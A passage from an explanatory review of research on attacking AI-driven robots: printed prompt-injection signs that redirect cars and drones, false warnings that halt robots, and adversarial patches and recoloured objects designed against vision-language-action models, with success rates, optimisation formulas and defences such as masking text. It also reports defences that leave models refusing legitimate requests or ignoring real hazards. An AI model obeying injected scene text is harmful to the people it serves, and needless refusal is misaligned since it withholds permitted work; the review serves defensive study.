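Only the last two rows involve a physical robot. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the small car drove in the corridors of a university building, and the printed signs overrode its navigation. Another vehicle blocked its way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers took photographs from the car's viewpoint in varied positions and lighting, so the percentages appear to count the model's commands rather than collisions. In one case GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a crash, then cited the sign as evidence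 that doing so was safe. The team also tested the drone in a closed-loop simulation, where it landed on the safe roof in every run without the sign but was diverted to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with it.

Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded in 6.3% of cases, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 25.5%, and the full method succeeded in 72.8%. Refining the sign with InternVL's public weights gave essentially the same performance, so white-box access added little to this attack.

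*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also removes the need to query the target. The attacker knows the robot's name but can't see the user's request. The method, PPIA, uses a language model to write 100 candidate texts. It then tests how well a surrogate VLM reads each one in simulated scenes, and keeps the text whose exact words the surrogate gives the highest average probability. It also uses another open model to identify parts of the scene likely to attract the target's attention.

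This search selects for legible text, and much of the text's persuasive effect comes from using the robot's name. In a small preliminary experiment, the researchers told four chatbots that their name was Nova. All four followed text in an image when it addressed Nova, and none did when it addressed Bob. A robot whose instructions never mention its name might be less susceptible.

In two simulators, PPIA succeeded against GPT-4o in 88% to 98% of trials, depending on the task, but against Claude 3.5 Haiku in only 16% to 35%. In a later test, a real ground vehicle sent its camera images to a server, where a VLM chose its movements. Success in navigation tasks ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. A trial counted as a success if the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the model's answer, which is a looser test than whether the vehicle went where the attacker wanted. The attack also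 worked less often when the text was harder to read. With GPT-4o, success fell from 93% when the text was one metre away to 36% at five metres, and to 12% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees.

The two vehicle experiments are the best evidence here that printed instructions can affect a physical robot's decisions. Software chose the text in both, so their success rates shouldn't be used to estimate how often a note written by a person on the spot would work. The sorting experiment is closer to that situation, but it didn't involve a moving robot.

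### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and tests on somewhat newer ones show no steady improvement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, photographed printed texts through smart glasses and tested 12 models. The texts tried to make the model refuse a task, give wrong directions or call a hazard safe. Three of the results were:

| Model | Refusal | Wrong directions | Hazard called safe |
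|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23.0% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer Gemini model was much harder to mislead on two tasks and easier on the other. Each rate appears to come from about 26 photographs, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Qwen3-VL-235B did far worse than its smaller relative had on the sorting table, although the tasks and texts differed. Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally more vulnerable. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) reports that malicious instructions placed in a robot's environment succeeded 75% of the time against a Qwen3-VL model, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. A buyer therefore can't infer a robot's resistance from the family or size of its model.

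GPT-5 resisted in a different way. In one set of tests in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which added text to images, it followed none of the misleading instructions but also only 3.7% of the helpful ones, even though it could read them. None of these experiments includes the leading models of late 2026.

### Masking text and checking plans

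Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences on the sorting table. The simplest, an added instruction to ignore any writing in the scene, cut the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. But with the full sorting rule, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time.

The second defence, verification, gave the image, the original command and the proposed plan to the same model in a separate call and asked it to correct any departure from the command. The attack success rate fell to 4.1% for GPT-4o, 2.9% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. The checker could still read the note, so it had the same weakness as the planner. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used notices that claimed authority or cited safety.

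Masking was the only defence that reduced attack success to zero for all three models. Software located the text in each photograph and covered it with a plain colour before the VLM received the image. This defence doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it works only if the software finds the text. Chang and colleagues point out that text-recognition tools often fail on low-contrast writing.

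None of the three defences made the models worse at sorting plastic fruit when the harmless control note was present, but that task requires no reading. Masking would hide shelf labels from the warehouse robot and could leave the home robot unable to distinguish medicine bottles that differ only in their labels. A warehouse could recover some of this information with a separate barcode reader that passes only a location or product number to the planner. Few homes have labels that would allow this.

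Masking only suspicious text preserves more information but lets more attacks through. Ling and colleagues found that attacks could get past a keyword filter because their texts didn't need obviously malicious words. Li and colleagues used a language model to score each piece of text and blurred the high-scoring ones. Against Qwen3-VL-235B, this reduced the attacks' success rate on the three tasks from 100% to between 11.5% and 15.3%. An attacker who can leave several notes, or the same note for several days, may still succeed.

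### The wet-paint warning

Ignoring all writing can be dangerous even when nobody is attacking. Chang and colleagues asked a real robot arm, with GPT-4o as its planner, to put a toy rabbit in a box. A handwritten note warned that the toy's paint was wet and that nobody should touch it, but the model ignored the warning and planned to move the toy. In another trial, they placed artwork nearby that contained a phrase about stopping. The model mistook the phrase for a safety alert and refused a legitimate request.

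The model can't reliably distinguish writing in a scene that should influence its actions from writing that shouldn't. The researchers call this problem trust-boundary confusion. A blanket filter can't solve it. When they tested one on an image-editing program that used GPT-4o, the program followed neither the misleading text nor the helpful text.

The paper's own defence uses three model calls. The first lists all writing and symbols in the image, the second classifies them as helpful or misleading, and the third makes the plan. On the image-editing program, misleading text succeeded at most 5.3% of the time across seven styles of attack, while the program followed helpful text in 81% to 100% of cases. The system also handled the wet paint and the artwork correctly, but those were two demonstrations with one robot arm, and most of the measurements come from image editing. The extra calls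 also add delay, which matters more for a moving robot than for image editing.

A harder problem is that the judge can assess only whether a warning is plausible, and the wet-paint note would read the same beside a dry toy. Knowing who wrote the note would help, but Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works only with a closed set of trusted people, such as the members of a household. They regard it as impractical on public streets, where a robot may need to understand a stranger's sign. Homes and warehouses are closer to a closed set, so their robots could accept new destinations only from a resident's app or the warehouse's management system, rather than from signs.

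That rule leaves open how the robot should treat warnings. A cautious designer might let unauthenticated writing make the robot pause or ask a person, but never give it a new task. The robot would then avoid the wet paint, but anyone with a pen could stop the robot.

### False warnings that stop a robot

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied this kind of halt using speech. They gave four VLMs images of household scenes, a task and a transcript of what a simulated home robot had heard. They added short warnings to the transcript, like those a person might shout in an emergency. They used no physical robot or printed sign, so the results don't show how often a written warning would work.

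The five most effective phrases stopped the undefended robot in 71.0% of trials with Gemini 3 Flash, 70.4% with GPT-5 Nano, 84.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B and 45.0% with InternVL3.5. Two different warnings usually worked better than the same warning twice. In a separate test with GPT-5 Nano, one warning stopped the robot in 64.6% of trials, a repeated warning in 69.4% and two different warnings in 96.7%. The models seem to treat different warnings as independent evidence of danger, even when they come from the same attacker.

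Telling the models to distrust everything they heard reduced these stops to 5.0% for Gemini and 1.7% for GPT-5 Nano, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazard alerts. Qwen also stopped less often, but it frequently acknowledged the warning instead of continuing the task, which also delays the work. The instruction caused some of this behaviour even without an attack.

Printed text could cause similar delays. On the sorting table, some of the most successful notes were worded as safety notices, but they changed the robot's plan rather than halting it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies scene text that slows a robot by prolonging its reasoning, without giving it a different instruction.

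Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that blocking the robot's path or unplugging it would be simpler, but staff may mistake the robot's response to a false warning for sensible caution.

Across all the tests, a false report of a spill on the floor stopped the robot in only 2.4% of trials, while a false report of an overheating motor stopped it in 10.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the camera image, which could contradict the spill but not the motor fault. A temperature sensor in the motor would let the robot check for overheating too, but most robots can't test whether paint is wet without touching it.

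## How much an attacker must know to design an effective patch

Anyone who can write a false notice can guess how a robot might respond to it. Adversarial patches are harder to design than false notices because nobody can tell by looking which arrangement of colours will mislead a model. Software has to find the arrangement by calculating or testing its effect on a model, so the designer needs access to one, though not necessarily the robot's own.

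In most experiments on attacks that researchers call "black-box", the designer had every weight of a similar model or could send the target a huge number of test images, although the term suggests that the attacker knows almost nothing. The control experiments with unoptimised patterns are a better guide to what an unskilled person could do.

### Choosing the pixels

Let $x$ be a camera image, $c$ the instruction and $\pi$ the robot's model, which turns them into a movement. The patch $\delta$ is a grid of colour values. The mask $M$ equals 1 for pixels that the patch covers and 0 for the rest, so the model receives the image

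$$x_\delta = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The designer then looks for the patch

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,J\big(\pi(x_\delta, c),\, \pi(x, c)\big)\big].$$

The loss $J$ grows as the robot's movement with the patch differs more from its movement without it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many images, instructions and patch positions, and often over simulated changes in angle and brightness, so that one pattern works throughout a task. An attacker who wants a particular movement can replace $J$ with a measure of how close the robot comes to making it.

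Software designs the patch by repeatedly making small changes to its colours in whichever direction raises the average loss. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels, the size used in several of these experiments, has 7,500 colour values. An attacker who has the model's weights can find how each value affects the loss with a single backward calculation through the model. An attacker without the weights who tested one value at a time would need thousands of queries for each small improvement.

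| What the designer has | How it helps | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| The target's full weights | The designer can calculate how every colour value affects the output | The maker's staff, or anyone if the robot runs a public model unchanged |
| The target's outputs for chosen images | The designer can test patterns and keep improving them | Someone with the same robot, or with access to a service that runs its model |
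| A surrogate's full weights | The designer can do the calculation on the surrogate and hope the patch also misleads the target | Anyone who can download and run a similar model |
| No model | The designer can only print an arbitrary pattern | Anyone |

### Attacks that use the target's own weights

Later researchers describe *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) as the first systematic study of patches against VLAs. Wang, Han and colleagues had all the weights of OpenVLA, a public model that controls an arm with seven numbers per step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA selects each position and rotation value from 256 narrow bins. A patch that makes it select the wrong bin may have little effect, because neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement.

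The researchers therefore wrote losses that depend on the movement. One drives the chosen values towards the far end of their range, another turns the arm away from its intended direction, and a third pulls the arm towards a movement the attacker specifies. The researchers report that the task failure rate rose by up to 100% in simulation and 43% in real-world tests.

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents EDPA, an attack that reduces what the attacker needs to know. It uses only the weights of the encoders, the parts of a VLA that convert the image and the instruction into numbers. EDPA designs the patch to make the encoded image differ as much as possible from its encoding without the patch, and to disrupt the match between the encoded image and the instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the large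 language model that chooses the movement, or any details of the arm.

"Model-agnostic" here means that the same method works on several models, but the designer still needs each target's encoder weights and makes a new patch for each. On OpenVLA, EDPA caused every simulated task to fail, while the attacks by Wang and colleagues, which also use the rest of the weights, caused about 97% to fail. Ignoring most of the model therefore did not weaken the attack. EDPA was weaker against two models that also use a wrist camera, causing about 65% of tasks to fail on OpenVLA-OFT and 46% on $\pi_0$. Those tests also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers pasted a different patch into each camera's images, which a single printed sheet couldn't reproduce.

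All these EDPA results come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks that most patch researchers use. LIBERO has four families of tasks, and the averages here weight each family equally.

### Attacks that use repeated queries

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested an attacker who can't see a model's weights but can send it images and instructions and observe the predicted movements. Their method, DURA, starts with an ordinary picture and uses an image generator to keep the patch looking natural. At each update, it makes many variants of the patch, scores each by how close the model's predicted movement comes to the attacker's target, and shifts the patch towards the better variants.

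Each patch took 100 updates of 2,048 queries each, or 204,800 queries in total. At one query a second, a patch would take about 57 hours. With access to the model's full weights, the same method reached high failure rates within minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

| OpenVLA in simulation | Tasks failed |
|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 39.5% |
| Patch designed with queries | 86.0% |
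| Patch designed with full weights | 100% |

Han and colleagues call all these failures "attack success", even though nearly a quarter of the tasks failed with no attacker present. The attack is also weaker with fewer queries. In a separate test with 12,800 queries per patch, the failure rate was 49%.

To make these queries, an attacker must feed edited images directly into the model. They might be able to do this through the maker's online service or on a robot they have bought and opened up. A visitor can't print 204,800 patches and show them to someone else's robot. The online service's operator might also notice so many nearly identical images from one customer.

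The researchers also printed a patch and showed it to a real arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it and froze again when they put it back. This sequence is much stronger evidence that the patch caused the freezing than a single failed attempt would be. However, the test covered only one task, and it compared the patch only with no patch, so an ordinary printed picture might have had some effect too.

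Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used queries to design a patterned ball with a radius of three centimetres. Their method needs only two test runs per update. It adds a random pattern of small changes $\Delta$ to the texture $P$, subtracts the same changes in a second run, and compares the losses $L$:

$$g \approx \frac{L(P + a\Delta) - L(P - a\Delta)}{2a}\,\Delta.$$

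Each entry of $\Delta$ is +1 or −1, $a$ sets the size of the changes, and $g$ is a noisy estimate of how every colour value affects the loss. Each run is a complete simulated task. Making 500 updates for each combination of two models and 13 tasks would take 26,000 runs with the ball present if the software skipped none. The researchers say the design took about a week on one graphics processor. They also needed a simulator that reported the arm's position and whether each task had succeeded, which is much more than a bystander could record.

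In simulation, the ball reduced average success by 31 to 40 percentage points. In the harder scenes, which had varied lighting and irrelevant objects, both models' success rates fell from about one in three to about one in fifty. On a real two-armed robot, average success over five tasks fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT, one of the models, and from 60.2% to 28.4% for $\pi_0$.

The study did not test a plain or randomly coloured ball, so some of the drop in success may have come from having an unexpected object on the table. In another experiment, the researchers optimised the texture with only the least effective part of their loss function, and the ball lowered success by 8 to 12 points. A plain ball would probably do no more harm than that, so the texture probably caused most of the drop in simulation.

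### Attacks designed on a surrogate

An attacker who can't query the target can still design a patch on another model. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this a strict black-box attack because they used no information about the target except its public name, but they had full white-box access to a surrogate model, OpenVLA. Their method, UPA-RFAS, changes how the surrogate represents the whole scene, draws its attention to the patch and weakens the connection between the image and the instruction.

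A patch can transfer in this way if the two models represent images similarly. Suppose the target's representation of an image is roughly the surrogate's representation multiplied by a matrix $A$. If the patch moves the surrogate's representation by $\Delta z$, then it moves the target's by $\Delta g$, where

$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert \geq \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert - \varepsilon.$$

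Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error from treating the relation as a matrix multiplication. Lu and colleagues found that such a relation explained about 65% of the variation in a target's representation. This supports the general idea, but the inequality guarantees little, because if the target lacks even one feature that the surrogate represents, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is zero and the patch need not change the target's representation. Even if the representation does change, the robot may not fail.

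The experiments show how much the choice of surrogate matters. The table gives simulated task success rates for patches designed on OpenVLA.

| Target | No patch | Patch designed on simulated images | Patch designed on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all task families | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each family | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
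| $\pi_0$ | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT descends from OpenVLA but uses a different method of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. $\pi_0$ has a different architecture and training data, and the patches had little effect on it. The paper labels the results in the last column "physical" because the patches were designed using images from real robots, but they were tested in the simulator.

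The same paper also includes trials on a real robot, which attempted three tasks three times each with a patch in view and failed every time. If the attempts were independent, nine failures out of nine are compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72%. The researchers present the trials as qualitative and report no comparison with a random patch.

Lu and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues about why many optimised patches come to resemble part of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that VLAs have become oversensitive to arms because an arm appears in almost every training image, a weakness that many models would share. Lu and colleagues think the resemblance shows that the patch has fitted its surrogate too closely to work well on other models. Their transfer results favour this explanation, at least for the older attacks, under which the all-task version of OpenVLA-OFT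 still succeeded in 41% to 69% of tasks.

### What a random pattern can do

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between skilled and unskilled attackers. Its attack, OAPA, uses a flat square patch with 25-centimetre sides. The team designed the patches on a surrogate, FastWAM, which is a world action model, a robot model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. They had its full weights, so the FastWAM results are white-box. They then tested the same patches on four other models, whose weights and outputs they had not used in the design.

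Besides the model's weights, the team used the simulator's camera images, the parameters of a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the depth of the scene, and the reference positions of the objects. With these, software could calculate how one flat patch would look from both cameras and which parts other objects would hide. A simulator supplies this information exactly, but an attacker targeting a real kitchen would have to measure it or hope that a patch designed in a simulated kitchen also worked there.

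The team made one patch using a loss based on cosine distance, which measures changes in the direction of the model's internal representation. A second patch, made using a loss that also measures changes in the representation's size, performed similarly. For comparison, they tested a patch of random colours with the same dimensions and position. Each percentage in the table comes from 400 simulated runs. The last column is the drop in success from the random patch divided by the drop from the cosine patch.

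| Model | No patch | Random patch | Cosine patch | Random patch's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% | 53% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% | 25% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% | 21% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% | 19% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 11% |

On FastWAM, the random patch, which takes no skill to design, reduced success by 33.25 percentage points, just over half the cosine patch's 63-point reduction. On LaWAM, the random patch reduced success by 6.75 points, about a tenth of the cosine patch's 62.25. The two models had similar success rates under the cosine patch, so the random patch's greater relative effect on FastWAM comes mainly from that model's greater sensitivity to any unfamiliar pattern. An unskilled attacker cannot know which kind of model a robot runs.

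The patch's position also mattered. For these results, the team placed each patch according to which object the robot had to handle. When they moved the cosine patch to other parts of the table, FastWAM succeeded in 73% to 86% of runs, more often than with a random patch near the right object. Knowing the robot's task therefore helped the attacker more than having FastWAM's weights. Someone who lives with a robot could easily know its task. On LaWAM, neither advantage helped much alone, but together they brought success down to 36.75%.

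The team also printed both optimised patches and reported that the patches disrupted a real robot's tasks, but the main paper gives no success rates for those trials. The comparison with a random patch comes entirely from simulation.

Even a plain grey patch may be effective. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tested OpenVLA with patches that covered 5% of the image at random positions. Average success fell from 68.8% to 49.0% with random noise and to 48.2% with plain grey. Part of the drop probably came from covering things the robot needed to see. Lu and colleagues report that OpenVLA's success fell only from 76.5% to 71.7% with random-noise patches of almost the same size, placed in positions chosen to avoid covering objects.

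These results make an unskilled attack plausible but not very useful. The attacker can't choose what the robot does wrong, and could cause the same failures by draping a towel over the dishes. An owner could also cause them by accident with a bright placemat, so makers have a reason to fix the problem even if nobody attacks. Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's image encoder on patched images, which removed almost all of the unskilled attacker's effect in simulation. After retraining, random noise raised the average failure rate only from 26.8% to 27.2%, but 65.8% of tasks still failed with an EDPA patch. The retraining also lowered ordinary performance by 1.6 points.

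An unskilled person could print a patch that someone else designed. OAPA makes this easier because one pattern works across many tasks and several models. In tests with two objects, the team moved the patch from the first object to the second without changing the pattern. In about 90% of failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly. The person placing such a patch could choose which object the robot mishandled, though not how, and would not need a model or a graphics processor. A threat model should therefore describe the designer separately from the person who places the patch.

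### Whether open weights give attackers full access

Anyone can download OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and several newer robot models. If a robot runs one of them unchanged, an outsider has the same weights as its owner, so the white-box results apply fairly directly. The newer models are also vulnerable. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) presents white-box patches for $\pi_{0.5}$, whose makers tested it in real homes, and for SmolVLA, a smaller public model. In simulation, a patch that appeared ten times during each run cut the success rate from 54.4% to 26.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 41.4% to 6.2% for SmolVLA.

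A company that sells robots is more likely to fine-tune a public model on its own data and keep the result private. Attackers then lack white-box access to the robot's model, but they can still use the public one as a surrogate. Keeping the model private can therefore give little protection. For example, a patch designed on OpenVLA-OFT's public ancestor cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75%.

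Pang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows even less. This attacker has no robot model at all, only the public VLM that the robot's developers started from and some images and instructions typical of the robot's tasks. They argue that robot training data are too few and too narrow to replace everything the VLM learned, so the robot's model should keep some of the VLM's weaknesses. Patches designed on the public VLM substantially reduced success for some VLAs, especially in tasks that required locating an object precisely.

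Their results also provide the best argument that an attacker needs to know the target model. The effect nearly vanished when fine-tuning had substantially changed the model's shared representation of images and language, or when the model produced movements by refining them over several steps, as $\pi_{0.5}$ does. Horiba and colleagues could mislead $\pi_{0.5}$ using its own weights, so the refinement seems to protect it mainly from patches designed on a different model. However, the two teams used versions with different cameras, so the comparison is imperfect.

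The attack also worked best with the correct ancestor, which gives makers a reason not to reveal it. Many already disclose almost nothing about their models. This secrecy is weak protection, because a job advertisement or former employee could reveal the ancestor's name, and the maker can't easily change the ancestor in robots it has already sold.

A model can also be vulnerable when no closely related model is public. Patches designed on OpenVLA barely affected $\pi_0$, but the OAPA patch, designed on FastWAM, cut $\pi_0$'s success rate from 93% to 26%. Some of that difference must come from the patch's size and position, since OAPA's random pattern did more harm to $\pi_0$ than the optimised patch by Lu and colleagues. None of these teams reports testing a patch on a commercial robot that runs a private model.

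White-box access is a reasonable assumption for a robot that runs a public model unchanged, such as one in a university laboratory or a small company. If the robot runs a private fine-tuned model, a more realistic assumption is that the attacker has a surrogate model of unknown quality. Watching the robot doesn't make up for the lack of access to its model. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) designs patches from the opening moments of a run, but it also uses the model's internal attention maps.

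In experiments by Lu and colleagues, patches designed on a surrogate model reduced the target model's success rate by 6 to 92.5 percentage points. An attacker who can't query the robot's model won't know where in that range a patch falls until they put it in front of the robot, where someone may see them.

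## Whether an attack survives changing light, viewpoint and clutter

A pattern that misleads a model as a digital image must also mislead it when printed on paper or painted on an object and seen through a robot's camera in an ordinary room. Researchers call this physical realizability. Printing, lighting, camera movement and other objects can all make the camera's image differ from the one the designer intended.

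### From the file to the camera image

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a file can specify, and the printed colours shift with the room's lighting. Glare from a lamp may hide part of a pattern printed on a glossy sheet. The camera also adjusts its exposure, so the whole pattern gets darker when a bright window comes into view.

*TRAP* (2026) found that patches targeting a VLA's reasoning generally stopped working once printed if their design didn't allow for colour changes. Huang, Zhu and colleagues therefore photographed a printed colour chart and trained a small network to predict how their camera would record each colour. The network was fitted to their own printer, camera and lighting, so an attacker who has never used the robot's camera would have to guess the correction.

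Distance and angle determine how much detail reaches the model. A flat sheet of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears in the image with a width of roughly

$$w \approx \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $\theta$ is the angle by which the sheet is turned away from the camera. Take an invented camera with $f = 600$. A 20-centimetre sheet that faces it from one metre away is 120 pixels wide. At three metres the width falls to 40 pixels, and if the sheet is also turned by 60 degrees, to 20. A patch with 50 columns of colour can't keep its detail in 20 pixels.

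Movement blurs the detail further. If each exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second and the same camera moves sideways at half a metre per second, the camera travels one centimetre per exposure and smears a point one metre away across six pixels. Dim light increases the blur because the camera needs longer exposures. Objects on top of the sheet hide part of the pattern completely.

Written instructions still work under most colour changes because they only have to be legible, but distance and angle still matter. PI3D, the method in *Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026), takes the attacker's text as given and searches for a position and orientation for the sign that make a model follow the text while the sign still looks naturally placed. A second model judges how natural the placement looks, so people in the room might still find it odd.

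Li and Chen tested PI3D in three rendered environments (an office, a home and a suburban street) and in three real places of the same kinds. In the rendered environments, the camera followed either a robot-like route of straight lines or the irregular route of a person exploring. They report that the attack was effective against several models along varied routes. In both the rendered and the real tests, an attack counted as successful if the model gave a false answer, such as describing an office as a library, so the results don't show what a robot would do next.

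### The dispute over moving cameras

In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* argued that changes in distance and angle would protect self-driving cars from these attacks. A car sees a stop sign from many distances and angles as it approaches. The altered signs of the time fooled a network from only a few of them, so the car would read the sign correctly in most of its images.

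*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which appeared the same month, introduced a way to design for the variation. The method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for the pattern

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[J(\delta, t)\big],$$

where $t$ is a viewing condition, such as a particular combination of angle, distance and brightness, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of conditions that the designer has chosen. $J(\delta, t)$ measures how well pattern $\delta$ achieves the attacker's aim under condition $t$. Software simulates a few randomly drawn conditions at each step of the design.

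The method's developers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had all worked on the sceptical paper, changed their position five months later. Their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) describes physical objects that fooled object detectors, although the alterations had to be large. These results showed that a moving camera does not make physical attacks impossible, but an attack may still work only under some of the conditions a robot meets.

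EOT makes a pattern robust only to the variations that the designer samples. If the designer samples angles up to 30 degrees, a view from 60 degrees doesn't count toward the average, so the pattern will work there only by luck. A pattern can also score well on average yet always fail in a fifth of the sampled conditions. Sampling more conditions makes an effective pattern harder to find, because the same pattern has to work in all of them.

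In simulation, Huang and colleagues designed their patches on 25 arrangements of objects, and the robot carried out the attacker's task almost as often with 10 new arrangements (51.6% of runs) as with the original ones (52.5%). Covering 10% of the patch, at its centre, cut the attack success rate to 20.0% for one model, 2.8% for another and zero for GraspVLA, which had followed uncovered patches in about three-quarters of runs. Covering 10% at the edge weakened the attack much less on the first two models but still cut its success rate to 8.6% on GraspVLA. Each figure appears to come from about 35 runs. They suggest that including covered patches in the design might have made the patch more robust.

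Unfamiliar tasks can also weaken an attack. Liu and colleagues designed the OAPA patch on one family of simulated tasks and tested it on three others. On one of these, the patch cut the Cosmos Policy model's success rate from 100% to 7%, but on another it cut the rate only to 74%.

### Wrist cameras and solid objects

A fixed camera above a table sees a sheet of paper from the same distance and angle throughout a task, so the pattern on the paper mainly has to survive changes in lighting and anything that passes in front of it. A camera on the robot's wrist moves closer, tilts and may turn away, so the same pattern must work across many more views.

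Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, measured the effect of viewing angle in simulation. A small neural network, much simpler than a VLA, guided a gripper with a wrist camera towards a soup can. They put an adversarial pattern either on a flat surface or all over a mustard bottle, using EOT for both. The pattern was meant to make the gripper go to this decoy instead.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch: gripper reaches decoy | Flat patch: gripper misses can | 3D object: gripper reaches decoy | 3D object: gripper misses can |
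|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 10–20° | 61.4% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 66.8% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

The two decoys worked almost equally well when the camera saw them nearly face on. Beyond 60 degrees, the solid object attracted the gripper more than twice as often, because a flat sheet looks very narrow at steep angles while a bottle always has a side facing the camera. The experiment compared angles and shapes but did not include a fixed camera, so it supports the case for wrist cameras only indirectly. It also shows that their protection is limited, since a decoy that works from all sides still succeeded in 57.9% of runs on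 average.

The researchers then tested printed cubes and cylinders on a real robot with a wrist camera, in two settings, with 30 trials per object in each. The gripper came within 10 centimetres of the decoy in 60.0% and 73.3% of trials in the first setting and 50.0% and 53.3% in the second, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. In the first setting, the success rate was about 50% to 57% under steady dim or bright light, but fell to 37% under constantly changing light from a monitor. If each lighting test also had 30 trials, chance could explain much of that drop, although the second setting showed a similar one. When other objects hid 40% to 70% of the decoy, the gripper still approached it in 43% of trials in the first setting and 37% in the second.

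*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to VLAs by recolouring the object the robot has to pick up. In simulation, the recoloured objects raised the average failure rate from 24.1% to 88.1% for OpenVLA and from 2.8% to 69.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$. Random noise on the same objects raised it only to 31.1% and 7.4%, so an unskilled attacker would gain little from repainting an object.

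The researchers' design software had to reproduce the simulator's camera and lighting. Without the match in camera geometry, OpenVLA's failure rate under attack fell from 88.1% to 65.8%, and without the match in lighting, it fell to 76.8%. An attacker who has to estimate the geometry and lighting of a real kitchen would probably lose some effectiveness too.

Chen and colleagues also 3D-printed the objects and ran 100 trials of each task with a real arm and a single camera. Recoloured objects caused failure in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials, depending on how far the researchers shifted the object's position. A flat patch caused failure in 40.8% to 50.8%, and a flat patch designed with EOT in 49.8% to 56.6%. EOT helped the flat patch, but less than switching to a solid object did. The main paper gives no physical failure rate for ordinary objects, so these trials show which attack was stronger but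 not how many failures each one added.

### TRAP on a real robot

Huang and colleagues tested a more ambitious attack on GraspVLA, a model that predicts a box around its target before the arm moves. The user asked for a carrot, and the patch was meant to make the robot pick up a knife instead. The researchers had the model's weights. The robot used two fixed cameras, one in front and one at the side.

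A printed patch lying flat and uncovered on the table changed at least one of the robot's reasoning steps in 13 of 15 trials. In 5 of the 15, the robot picked up the knife. The researchers report no robot trials with an ordinary sheet of paper. But in simulation, GraspVLA completed the attacker's task in only 0.32% of runs with a patch of random noise, so ordinary mistakes probably don't explain why the robot picked up the knife in those five trials.

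Five out of 15 is a success rate of 33%, but so few trials leave the underlying rate very uncertain. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, it runs between

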